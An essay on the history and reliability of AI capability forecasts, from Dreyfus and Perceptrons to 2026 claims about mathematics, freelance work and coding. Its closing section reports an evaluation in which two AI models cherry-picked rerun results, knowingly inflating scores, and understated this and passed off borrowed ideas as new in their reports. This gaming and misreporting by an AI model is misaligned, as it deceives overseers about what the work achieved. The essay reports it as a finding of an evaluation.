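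Dreyfus went wrong when he extended his criticism of those methods to digital computers in general. Seymour Papert, in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, objected that Dreyfus took his inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to think none existed. Dreyfus had written dismissively of computer chess, and in 1967 he lost a game to a program called MacHack. Digital computers now handle chess, translation and ambiguous conversation. Dreyfus's defenders can fairly reply that the successful programs are networks loosely inspired by the brain, and that they learn patterns instead of following rules written by programmers. This supports his diagnosis of the earlier methods, but a funder who had followed his advice and waited for a different kind of machine would have missed the networks that succeeded.

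### "Perceptrons" and the neural networks

Researchers began building networks of artificial neurons in the 1950s. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe these researchers as the rivals of Simon and Newell's school, which tried to reproduce intelligence by manipulating symbols. In 1969 Minsky and Papert, who were on the symbolic side, published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what simple networks could not do.

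The best-known example is a light that should come on when exactly one of two switches is on. A single artificial neuron gives the switches weights *a* and *b*, adds up the weights of those that are on, and turns on the light if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. The light must stay off when both switches are off, so *t* must be at least zero. Each switch alone must turn it on, so *a* and *b* must both be greater than *t*. No choice of weights solves the problem, because *a* + *b* is then greater than 2*t*, and therefore greater than *t*, so the light also comes on when both switches are on.

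This 1969 proof is still sound. Researchers knew even then that a network with another layer of neurons between the switches and the light could solve the problem easily, but they lacked a good way to train such networks. Minsky and Papert suspected that extending their study to more layers would be sterile, but said that this was only an intuition. Funders nevertheless seem to have treated the book as a verdict on the whole approach. According to the textbook Muehlhauser quotes, money for neural networks "soon dwindled to almost nothing".

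In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation, which works backwards from a network's errors to adjust its weights, could train networks with several layers. Large data sets and faster chips later made the method far more powerful, and it is now used to train language models. It is uncertain how much sooner this would have happened with steadier funding, because the computers of the 1970s were probably too slow for the most impressive results. The sceptics were wrong to give a guess about networks with several layers the same authority as a theorem about networks with one.

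### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

The next boom, in expert systems, was more about usefulness than human-level intelligence. An expert system applies hundreds or thousands of rules that programmers collect from specialists, such as "if the customer orders this disk drive, add that cable". One such system, R1, checked orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. DuPont used about 100 expert systems. According to the same textbook, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

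In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. American companies soon formed a research consortium, and Britain set up a new programme, named after John Alvey, that restored much of the support it had withdrawn after the Lighthill report. Hirsch-Kreinsen describes the Japanese announcement as the start of an international race that also increased German funding. These governments were reacting mainly to a rival's ambition, which made AI seem urgent but was not evidence that the Japanese design would work.

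The Japanese project ended in 1992. Its engineers had built working parallel computers for logical reasoning, but not the conversational machines that had caught the public's attention. Industry largely ignored the designs. Expert systems also spread much more slowly than their promoters had forecast. Many companies found that the rules were expensive to collect and maintain, and that a system could fail badly on a case its rules did not cover. German firms cut their AI research and their support for institutes, but the research network formed during the boom was still useful in the 1990s.

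People close to the technology had anticipated this. In 1984 the AI researcher Drew McDermott opened a conference panel by warning that high expectations could end in an "AI winter". That same year, a *Fortune* article predicted that expert systems would outperform human experts only in a few very specialised applications. Muehlhauser quotes both, and both fit MacKenzie's certainty trough. A buyer could have accepted R1's success without believing the optimistic forecast by asking how much R1 had saved, and then how many of the buyer's own tasks resembled checking computer orders.

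### Speech, driverless cars and radiologists

Pieraccini (2026), in *The AI Illusion*, recalls that speech researchers in the 1990s thought natural spoken conversation with machines was a few years away, and kept saying so for decades. Pieraccini admits being one of them. Bill Gates made several predictions of when speech recognition would be mainstream, with dates ranging from 2002 to 2015. Companies raised money and launched products based on such promises.

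By 2026 people routinely talk to AI systems on their phones. Pieraccini says reaching that point took nearly thirty more years and "a completely different technology". Neural networks gradually replaced older systems, which combined separate statistical models of sounds and words. A buyer in 2010 had good reason to ignore another promise of success in a few years. But in 2011 Microsoft researchers used deep neural networks to cut errors on a standard test of telephone speech by about a third. After that result, the older method's failures were a much poorer guide to what would happen next.

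Driverless cars have also arrived late, and only in some places. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within about five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. By 2026 it was carrying paying passengers in several American cities, though most private cars still needed an attentive driver.

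California handled these claims in stages, much as drug regulators handle new medicines. A company needs one permit to test cars with a safety driver, another to test them without one, and another to serve the public. In October 2023 a car run by Waymo's rival Cruise struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had already hit, and dragged her along the road. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits, while Waymo continued operating.

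In 2016 Hinton told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. His prediction has held up better for reading images alone. In the Swedish MASAI trial of more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found more cancers than standard screening and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. But radiologists also choose scans, carry out procedures, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the result. In 2025 Hinton conceded that he had spoken too broadly and said he had been referring to image analysis. Medical schools and hospitals were right to ignore his advice, even though the technology behind it was real.

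### Can anyone score the forecasters?

Armstrong and colleagues looked beyond the famous cases, using a collection of 257 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The dates varied widely and showed no sign of converging. Excluding dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else. Over a third of all the dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

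Similar spreads do not show that experts and amateurs are equally accurate, though people often cite this as proof that experts predict AI no better. In 2014, nobody could yet score most of the dates. For example, someone who said in 2010 that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away meant 2025 to 2035. The study gives a good reason to distrust any single date, and it shows that optimists were wrong in the forecasts whose dates had already passed, but it doesn't show that the later dates were wrong.

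The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser examined 65 forecasts from the same collection and found that about 70% came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Only three of the 65 dated from 1971 to 1992. Researchers who expected slow progress may not have published forecasts.

More specific predictions are easier to score. Armstrong and colleagues split the forecasts for 2009 in Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them, allowing two extra years for them to come true. The volunteers rated 42% true or weakly true, 46% false or weakly false, and the rest impossible to classify. Armstrong's team thought 42% was impressive because many of the statements were detailed. Kurzweil scored himself much higher in his own reviews, in one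 case 102 out of 108. Institutions should therefore ask who scored any track record a forecaster cites.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at older forecasting exercises in many fields and found he could learn little from them, often because the forecasts were too vague or the facts needed to judge them were missing. Modern forecasting tournaments reduce this problem by fixing the questions and dates in advance.

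### Mistakes that recur

Enthusiasts have repeatedly treated success on a simple task as the first stage of success on a hard one, which a 1982 *Fortune* article called the "first-step fallacy". They did this with the Georgetown sentences, the early checkers programs and the robots that moved blocks. Some early researchers even believed that a machine that mastered chess would have mastered the core of human thought, but Deep Blue could only play chess. Enthusiasts also tend to forget the work surrounding a task, as Hinton did with radiology.

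Optimists in earlier AI booms were more often wrong about when a technology would arrive than about whether it would. The well-known examples make them look more accurate than they were, though, because people remember the promises that eventually came true and mostly forget the others, such as the logic computers of Japan's Fifth Generation project.

Sceptics usually described existing systems accurately and then claimed too much about future ones. Dreyfus extended a criticism of hand-written rules to all digital computers, and Lighthill extended the failures of small robots to a whole line of research. Funders did the same with ALPAC's findings and with *Perceptrons*. These conclusions lasted long after the evidence for them was out of date, because nobody had said which new result should reopen the question.

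Both sides also tended to assume that progress would come from the methods they were arguing about. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish problems that steady effort can solve from those that need a new idea, whose timing is much harder to predict. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematics problem still unsolved when they wrote in 2014.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and another Dartmouth organiser, avoided most of these mistakes. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different kind of computer, in which many components shared each function. Two years later he wrote that simulating networks of neurons had a long-range future but would probably produce nothing spectacular for a decade or two. He named a method, gave a rough date and allowed for a breakthrough in brain science that might bring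 that date forward. A funder who believed him would have kept a small neural network programme alive through the 1970s without promising anyone a product.

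## How do researchers and critics come to understate what AI can do?

Dreyfus and Lighthill mostly underestimated future systems. Researchers can also understate what current systems do, often while citing sound experiments. Samuel Bowman, a New York University researcher who worked on getting computers to handle human language and later joined the AI company Anthropic, collected examples in a 2021 paper, *When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution*. He revised it in 2022 as *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. The systems he wrote about are obsolete, but researchers still make some of the same mistakes with newer ones.

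### Old failures cited as current ones

In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested programs that answer questions about a paragraph of text. They gave each paragraph an extra sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. One question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. A program correctly answered John Elway, but switched to Jeff Dean when the extra sentence gave Dean's shirt number in an invented "Champ Bowl".

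The best system in a 2017 experiment scored 81 out of 100 on ordinary questions and 39 on the harder of two altered sets. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 89 and 69, so it made about half as many errors on the altered questions. The 2017 experiment was sound, but its results no longer described the best models. Bowman still found papers from 2020 that cited it as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

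Studies of a model's weaknesses usually appear well after the model does. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers on language model analysis from a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five examined only BERT, a Google model from 2018. The median delay between a model's release and the paper about it was nearly three years. At another conference later that year, the median delay was two years.

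When models change quickly, researchers who keep analyzing older ones can understate what AI can do. On a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, BERT did slightly worse than chance with few training examples, while DeBERTa, released in 2020, scored 96%. Programmers could use DeBERTa in almost the same way as BERT, so researchers could have run most of their analyses on both. Bowman accepts that careful analysis takes time and that there are good reasons to study a familiar model. But someone reviewing such a field will compare the newest models' successes with older models' failures, and may wrongly conclude that the successes are not real.

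### What an argument about "meaning" can show

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning. They defined meaning as a relation between language and something outside it, such as the speaker's intentions or the physical world. A system that has only encountered text has no access to anything outside it.

Bowman finds Bender and Koller's argument convincing under some common definitions of meaning, but points out that it predicts little about performance on tasks that involve only language. A program could translate every sentence correctly without having access to meaning in their sense. Other researchers nevertheless cited the argument as evidence about how well models perform. One paper cited it as showing that models cannot learn meaning from text alone, then proposed a better way to train models on text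 alone, which could not solve the problem if that claim were true.

Bender and Koller themselves encouraged the stronger reading. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. When an islander chased by a bear asks how to use some sticks for defence, the octopus has no useful reply. They also put a similar request to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and got nonsense. Today's chatbots answer such requests sensibly. This shows that the argument about meaning is a poor guide to what a system will be able to do, but does not refute the argument itself, partly because developers now train models on images and human feedback as well as text.

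Critics can switch between the everyday and technical senses of "understanding", just as LaCroix and colleagues say promoters do with "reasoning". A regulator who hears that an AI contract reader "doesn't understand contracts" should ask which mistakes the speaker expects it to make.

### Tests built from a model's own mistakes

Suppose testers give the contract reader 1,000 clauses and it classifies 940 correctly. They publish the 60 it got wrong as a new test. The system scores 0% on this test, though it hasn't changed. A similar system from another company will probably do badly too, because it is likely to make many of the same mistakes.

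Researchers build some test sets roughly as follows: they pay people to write questions while a model answers in real time, and keep the questions it gets wrong. This is a good way to find weaknesses. But as long as a model makes any mistakes at all, someone can build a test on which it scores zero, so Bowman calls absolute scores on such tests "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". People disagree about the right answer to many language questions, so testers could also build a test on which a careful person would score zero, by collecting the questions where that person disagreed with the majority.

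Later papers often leave out how the testers chose the questions. Bowman cites one that used results from such a test to claim that language models ignore negation. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known 2021 critique by Bender and others, argued that language models do not understand language at all, using results from a related method in which weak models filter the questions.

Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much less capable than the best available, and whether the testers designed the questions to trick it or a similar model. He deliberately applies the rule only to failures. Developers usually check that a new model can still do what the old one did, but few people check whether it still fails where the old one failed.

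### Do researchers understate AI in order to fight hype?

In the first version of his paper, Bowman attributed understatement mainly to a well-meant effort to avoid feeding hype. Some early readers agreed with his examples but thought ordinary academic incentives explained them better. Researchers who introduce a new method benefit if the old one looks bad. They also need to show that the problem they worked on is still unsolved. And many cite a paper based on what others have said about it, without checking whether its findings still apply.

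Several of Bowman's examples fit this explanation. Some papers cited Jia and Liang's experiment and then offered a fix for the weakness it had revealed. Fighting hype is an unlikely motive for saying that language systems cannot do something and then presenting one that can.

A paper from the same month shows how the incentive works. It introduced Delphi, a system that makes moral judgements, and reported that Delphi was right more than 90% of the time, compared with about 52% for OpenAI's GPT-3. But GPT-3 had received no examples of the task, and with a few examples and a better prompt it reached about 84%. The paper included both of GPT-3's scores, but its abstract gave only the lower one.

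Bowman largely accepted the criticism. He had discussed such motives in an earlier draft, but chose the kinder explanation partly because he wanted the researchers he was criticising to keep reading. He also pointed out that a growing share of language research analyses existing models rather than promoting new ones, so these incentives do not explain everything. Nobody has measured how much each motive contributes. Still, the readers' explanation helps identify papers that deserve extra caution. When researchers report a low score for an older system in a paper that introduces their own, an institution should trust that score about as much as a company's test of a competitor's product.

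### How far published tests lag behind the best models

Bowman's sample of ten papers was too small to show how common the delay was. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched 112,303 records published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 18,574 papers that tested named language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. An AI model read the titles and abstracts, and the full text of about a quarter of the papers, and two people checked a sample of its work.

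They compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and sets GPT-5 at 150. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the highest-scoring model it tested from the score of the best model publicly available at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which they could calculate one. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, or about ten months of progress at the frontier's average pace over the period.

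The gap also grew by 4.07 points a year. The best available models improved by about 12.5 points a year, while the models in published papers improved about two-thirds as fast. In the first months of 2026, a paper's best model was most often GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024.

Results from an old model would mislead few people if researchers limited their conclusions to that model. But Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general, and that this became more common over time. Someone who tests GPT-4o mini on diagnosis may write that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis", and a journalist may shorten that to "AI fails". Many papers also omit details that would help readers judge the result. For example, some models can reason at length before answering, and users can often turn this setting on or off. Only 21% of the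 full papers that tested such a model disclosed whether it was on.

The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence. Only 18% of the full papers gave the date of the test. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was 3.52 points, or between three and four months of progress. Papers that give dates may be more careful in other ways, so the true figure for the whole literature could be higher. But assuming a year between testing and publication also lowers the overall median, to 3.83 points. An institution that wants a single number should not rely on 10.45.

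The audit also gives no support to the idea that researchers choose weak models to make AI look bad. If they did, papers with negative findings would tend to test models further from the frontier than papers with positive findings. Gringras and Salahshoor found no clear difference, with an estimate of 0.29 points in the opposite direction (95% confidence interval −0.79 to 0.20). Even so, a delay of the same length can undermine negative findings more, because a newer model will probably keep an old one's abilities but not all of its failures.

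Gringras and Salahshoor say explicitly that a finding is not wrong just because the model tested was behind the frontier. They did not repeat any of the experiments with better models, so they cannot say how many conclusions would change. Some tasks may be just as hard for the newest model as for the one in the paper. A study of an old model may also be what a hospital needs if its staff use that model. The audit shows that readers often cannot tell how far a negative finding applies, which is a reason to look up the model and the date before repeating it.

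### When "AI" means several different things

Researchers can also treat quite different technologies as one. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz et al., 2026) examined 91 highly cited papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025 and sorted the systems into five types: hand-written rules, learned models that people can inspect, learned models that they cannot, general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, and agents that act over many steps.

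The reviewers could not tell which type of system 55% of the papers had studied. In 31%, the paper motivated its work with one type and studied another. For example, a paper might open with the dangers of opaque risk scores and then study a benefits calculator that follows written rules. And 41% of the papers drew at least one conclusion broader than their evidence supported. The papers most often studied opaque models trained for a single purpose, such as predicting fraud, and none studied agents.

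An overgeneralised conclusion may overstate AI's abilities as easily as understate them, so these figures are not a count of underclaims. A second coder reviewed each mark against a paper and could remove marks but not add them, which should make the totals conservative. But the second coder knew what the first had decided and may have agreed too readily. Officials are most likely to err by applying an accurate finding about one type of AI system to another. A chatbot from 2018 might have followed a script, while one from 2026 may run on a frontier model, so a study of the first provides very little evidence about the second.

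Officials may also mistake people's reluctance to use AI for evidence that it works badly. Sharoff compares two studies of AI in public debate. In an experiment with 5,734 people in the UK, participants preferred an AI mediator's statements on divisive issues to those of human mediators. In a survey, 1,850 people in Germany were less willing to join a debate if AI helped to run it, but they had not seen any of its work. The survey is useful to a government that needs people to turn up, but it is not evidence about how well AI can mediate.

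### Forecasters who expected too little

Forecasting tournaments can show whether experts underestimate AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to predict events in several fields, including AI, climate and nuclear weapons. Some were specialists, and others were superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in earlier tournaments.

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Four concerned well-known AI tests: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects; QuALITY, questions about long passages; and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities forecasters gave to the actual outcomes.

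| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters gave these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. Participants were too optimistic about green technology, so a general suspicion of new technology does not explain these low probabilities. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the specialists' was 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

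Improvements in language models raised scores on all four AI tests, so anyone who failed to expect those improvements was likely to get all four forecasts wrong. These errors should therefore not count as independent mistakes. Participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no relation to how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100, so the results do not show that people with more alarming views of AI were right about the longer term.

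The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys more than 300 specialists and 60 superforecasters. In 2025 it asked them how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2030. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven problems, six of which were unsolved at the time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the median answer was about 20% in both groups. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the title, said 40%, partly because he took seriously a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company might be about eighteen months from solving one.

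In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, the Riemann hypothesis. The forecasting question has not formally resolved, because the Clay institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet and then a wait of at least two years. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes the proof as about 17 million lines of code with no paper. Some forecasters may have expected a solution but doubted that these conditions would be met by 2030. Events with a 20% chance should also happen one time in five, so this result alone does not show that 20% was too low, though it is stronger evidence when considered with the earlier misses.

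A similar surprise came sooner on software tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the longest task a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. In late April and early May 2026, the panel predicted the longest task that any model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among specialists and 3.5 among superforecasters, compared with a best published result of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The best published result had doubled in under three weeks, while the panel had expected that to take eight months.

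Panel members have raised their expectations, though most only slightly. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, about three-quarters of them changed their estimate of AI's importance in 2040 by no more than one point on a ten-point scale. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that median benchmark forecasts were low even after the earlier misses. These medians don't show how much forecasters disagreed. A quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of the hardest problems on one programming test by 2030.

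The institute's account of the 2022 tournament mentions no AI forecast that proved too high. Individuals have made many that did, such as Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis, and the current panel's forecasts may also prove too high. The specialists' median forecast was that driverless cars would provide 7.3% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, up from an estimated 0.27% in late 2024. Mayland expected 2.2%, because companies have to build the cars and satisfy regulators city by city. Forecasters may be more likely to underestimate test scores than how quickly people will adopt a technology.

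Even a careful survey can be misquoted in a way that inflates expectations. The institute first reported a 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 would match its "rapid" scenario. In the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), a critic pointed out that the survey had asked what share of the panel would choose that scenario as the best match in 2030. A forecaster who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid", would also have answered 23%. The institute corrected the wording.

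### The case for strong scepticism

Critics of AI can still be right to demand evidence. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "artificial intelligence" is mainly a marketing term for unrelated kinds of automation. They describe chatbots as machines that extrude synthetic text, and think that predictions of both utopia and catastrophe help companies by making their products seem powerful. They advise people to ask what a system takes in and puts out, how it was evaluated, and who benefits or suffers from its use.

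Critics are right that the company selling an AI system should have to provide the evidence that it works. The company knows how it trained the system, which tests it ran and which results it left out. A hospital considering buying it knows none of this, and often cannot find out whether the test questions were in the training data. The hospital should not have to prove that the system fails, just as patients don't have to prove that a drug doesn't work. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that people should read announcements of new models as advertising, because companies have spent billions of dollars on the models and hope to attract billions more.

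But the burden of proof determines only what a buyer should do while evidence is missing, not whether the system works. Even when a system can read contracts, the company selling it often has not shown that it can. A law firm can decline to buy whether the system is incapable or just unproven. A safety research group preparing for misuse has to distinguish the two, because a model that nobody has shown to be dangerous may still be dangerous.

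Companies can also meet the burden of proof. Anyone with enough computing power can run a proof checker on Alpöge and Claude's code, and Anthropic's commercial interests do not affect the result. A critic who still thought the model could not do mathematics would need to say what further evidence they would accept. But the proof is not evidence that the model can review a lease, so a law firm would still need answers to Bender and Hanna's questions.

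## How have AI capability claims made in 2025 and 2026 held up?

It often took decades to learn whether the promises of earlier AI booms were right. Several well-known claims from 2025 and 2026 can already be checked, because the speaker named a task and somebody has since examined the work or repeated the test. Mathematicians exposed one false claim of success within days. Some accurate findings about what AI could not do were out of date within about a year.

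### Open problems in mathematics

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems when he died in 1996. Thomas Bloom runs a website that records which are still open. In October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, wrote that the company's GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

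Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems, and "open" on the website meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. Sellke had correctly described a literature search, but Weil, in repeating the statement, wrongly presented it as GPT-5 proving the results. *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that the post soon disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised. Bloom still thought GPT-5's ability to search the literature was useful and impressive.

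OpenAI's next famous claim about an Erdős problem was true. In May 2026, one of its models disproved an 80-year-old conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* calls the result the first AI proof that the top mathematics journal would probably have published if people had produced it alone. *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI released supporting remarks from outside mathematicians, including Bloom, with the announcement.

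On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, along with a short post, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The manuscripts report solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) adds that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service.

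*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems the model tried. OpenAI published the number of attempts, unlike the contract company that boasted about one lease without disclosing how many it had tried. But OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders know little about how the others were produced.

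One of the strongest results concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter lie on the line where their real part equals 1/2. Before October, nobody could rule out such zeros in any strip of fixed width beside that line. The model proved that none of them has a real part above 7/8, and a computer has checked the proof.

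Few errors have come to light. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on the same construction. Leech and colleagues count 14 more manuscripts that needed repairs, which they consider normal in advanced mathematics. Some results depend on others in the collection, so one mistake can invalidate several papers. For example, the proof about Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions, uses two other papers from the release.

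OpenAI had warned readers about such errors. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the computer science papers, quotes the company's note that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", meaning results without a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. According to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. But for about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. The post describes the corollary as impressive too, and notes that OpenAI never said the code covered more.

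A research funder who concluded from the Erdős episode that OpenAI's claims about open problems had a 5% chance of being right would have expected about 36 of the 722 papers to be right. Around 250 results have Lean code that states the main theorem, and the company has withdrawn three papers. The funder would have been wrong to apply a fixed discount to the company because of one failure. Weil's claim failed because nobody at OpenAI had checked whether the "open" problems were actually unsolved. The sensible response was to ask whether someone had searched the literature for the next result, and to believe the company more readily if someone had.

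It was also easy to underestimate AI. After the Erdős episode, Nusca concluded that GPT-5 was a better search engine but not the next Carl Friedrich Gauss, one of history's greatest mathematicians. That was a fair description of what GPT-5 had done, but a reader who took it as a lasting description of AI would have been wrong by May.

### From 2.5% to 41.3% of freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do paid freelance work. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, animation, game design and data analysis. The average project had taken a freelancer about 29 hours and cost about $630. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

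In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. Judges often found missing parts, files that would not open, or work of amateur quality. The finding was accurate and usefully corrected the idea that AI could already replace most remote workers, but it quickly went out of date. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21% in the same table.

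The top score therefore rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, from 2.5% to 41.3%, doubling roughly every three months. A planner who had assumed it would stay near 2.5% would have been badly wrong. The score can't keep rising at this pace, though, because two more doublings would take it past 100%.

The best agent fails almost six projects in ten, and a client can't tell from its score which ones. Somebody has to inspect every result, which may take real skill for an animation or a set of building plans. The projects also came with complete briefs, while human freelancers spend part of their time finding out what a client wants, so completing 41.3% of the projects doesn't mean the agent could do 41.3% of freelancers' jobs.

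### "90 percent of the code"

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He said programmers would still have to specify what the software should do and make design decisions.

Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of code within six months, but he didn't specify whose code. If he meant all code, the forecast failed. In October 2025, a month after the deadline, Google told investors that AI generated nearly half of its code. Google makes AI models itself, so most other firms were probably further behind. If he meant code at Anthropic, the forecast did much better, since he said that same month that the 90% figure was true there and at some of its customers. Anthropic did not publish the data behind this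 claim, and the figure depends on what counts as written by AI, such as whether to include a line that AI suggested and a programmer then half rewrote.

The broad version of the forecast failed, but anyone who dismissed the whole forecast for that reason would have missed a real change, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Amodei said that by early 2026 some of the strongest engineers he knew were handing almost all their coding to AI. *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of the newsletter Import AI by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, reports that people increasingly also use AI to write the tests and check the code. It also reports that the length of software task the best models complete half the time rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours in early 2026. Clark and Amodei both gain if people believe this, but METR,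 a separate organisation, measured the task lengths.

Institutions need to judge when a predicted change will happen as much as whether it will. A university that cut back its programming courses in 2025, expecting human coding to be over by the following March, would have acted too soon, but it would have been less wrong than one that assumed nothing would change for ten years. Simon's chess forecast came true thirty years late, whereas the narrow version of Amodei's came true roughly on time.

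### Can AI invent methods for training AI?

AI companies also say they are building automated AI researchers. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects to have one by 2028, and in 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought one was a few years away. It is too early to check either prediction, but evaluators can test what current models do when they work on a research problem without human help.

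*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI gave two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of AI chip time each to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. It measured the results against SDPO, a method human researchers had recently published in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and Epoch AI cut off their internet access.

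Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to SDPO, the human method. By a generous measure, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also slowed training. The figure fell to 15% when the evaluators compared results at similar training times and excluded the parts that broke the task's rules. Even that gain seemed to come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

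Both models claimed more than they had achieved. When they could not make progress, they reran almost identical experiments and kept the best results. Results vary by chance from run to run, so this makes a useless method look good. If scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of twenty runs will on average be nearly two points above the true score. The models' working notes show that both knew this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both reports also presented borrowed ideas as new.

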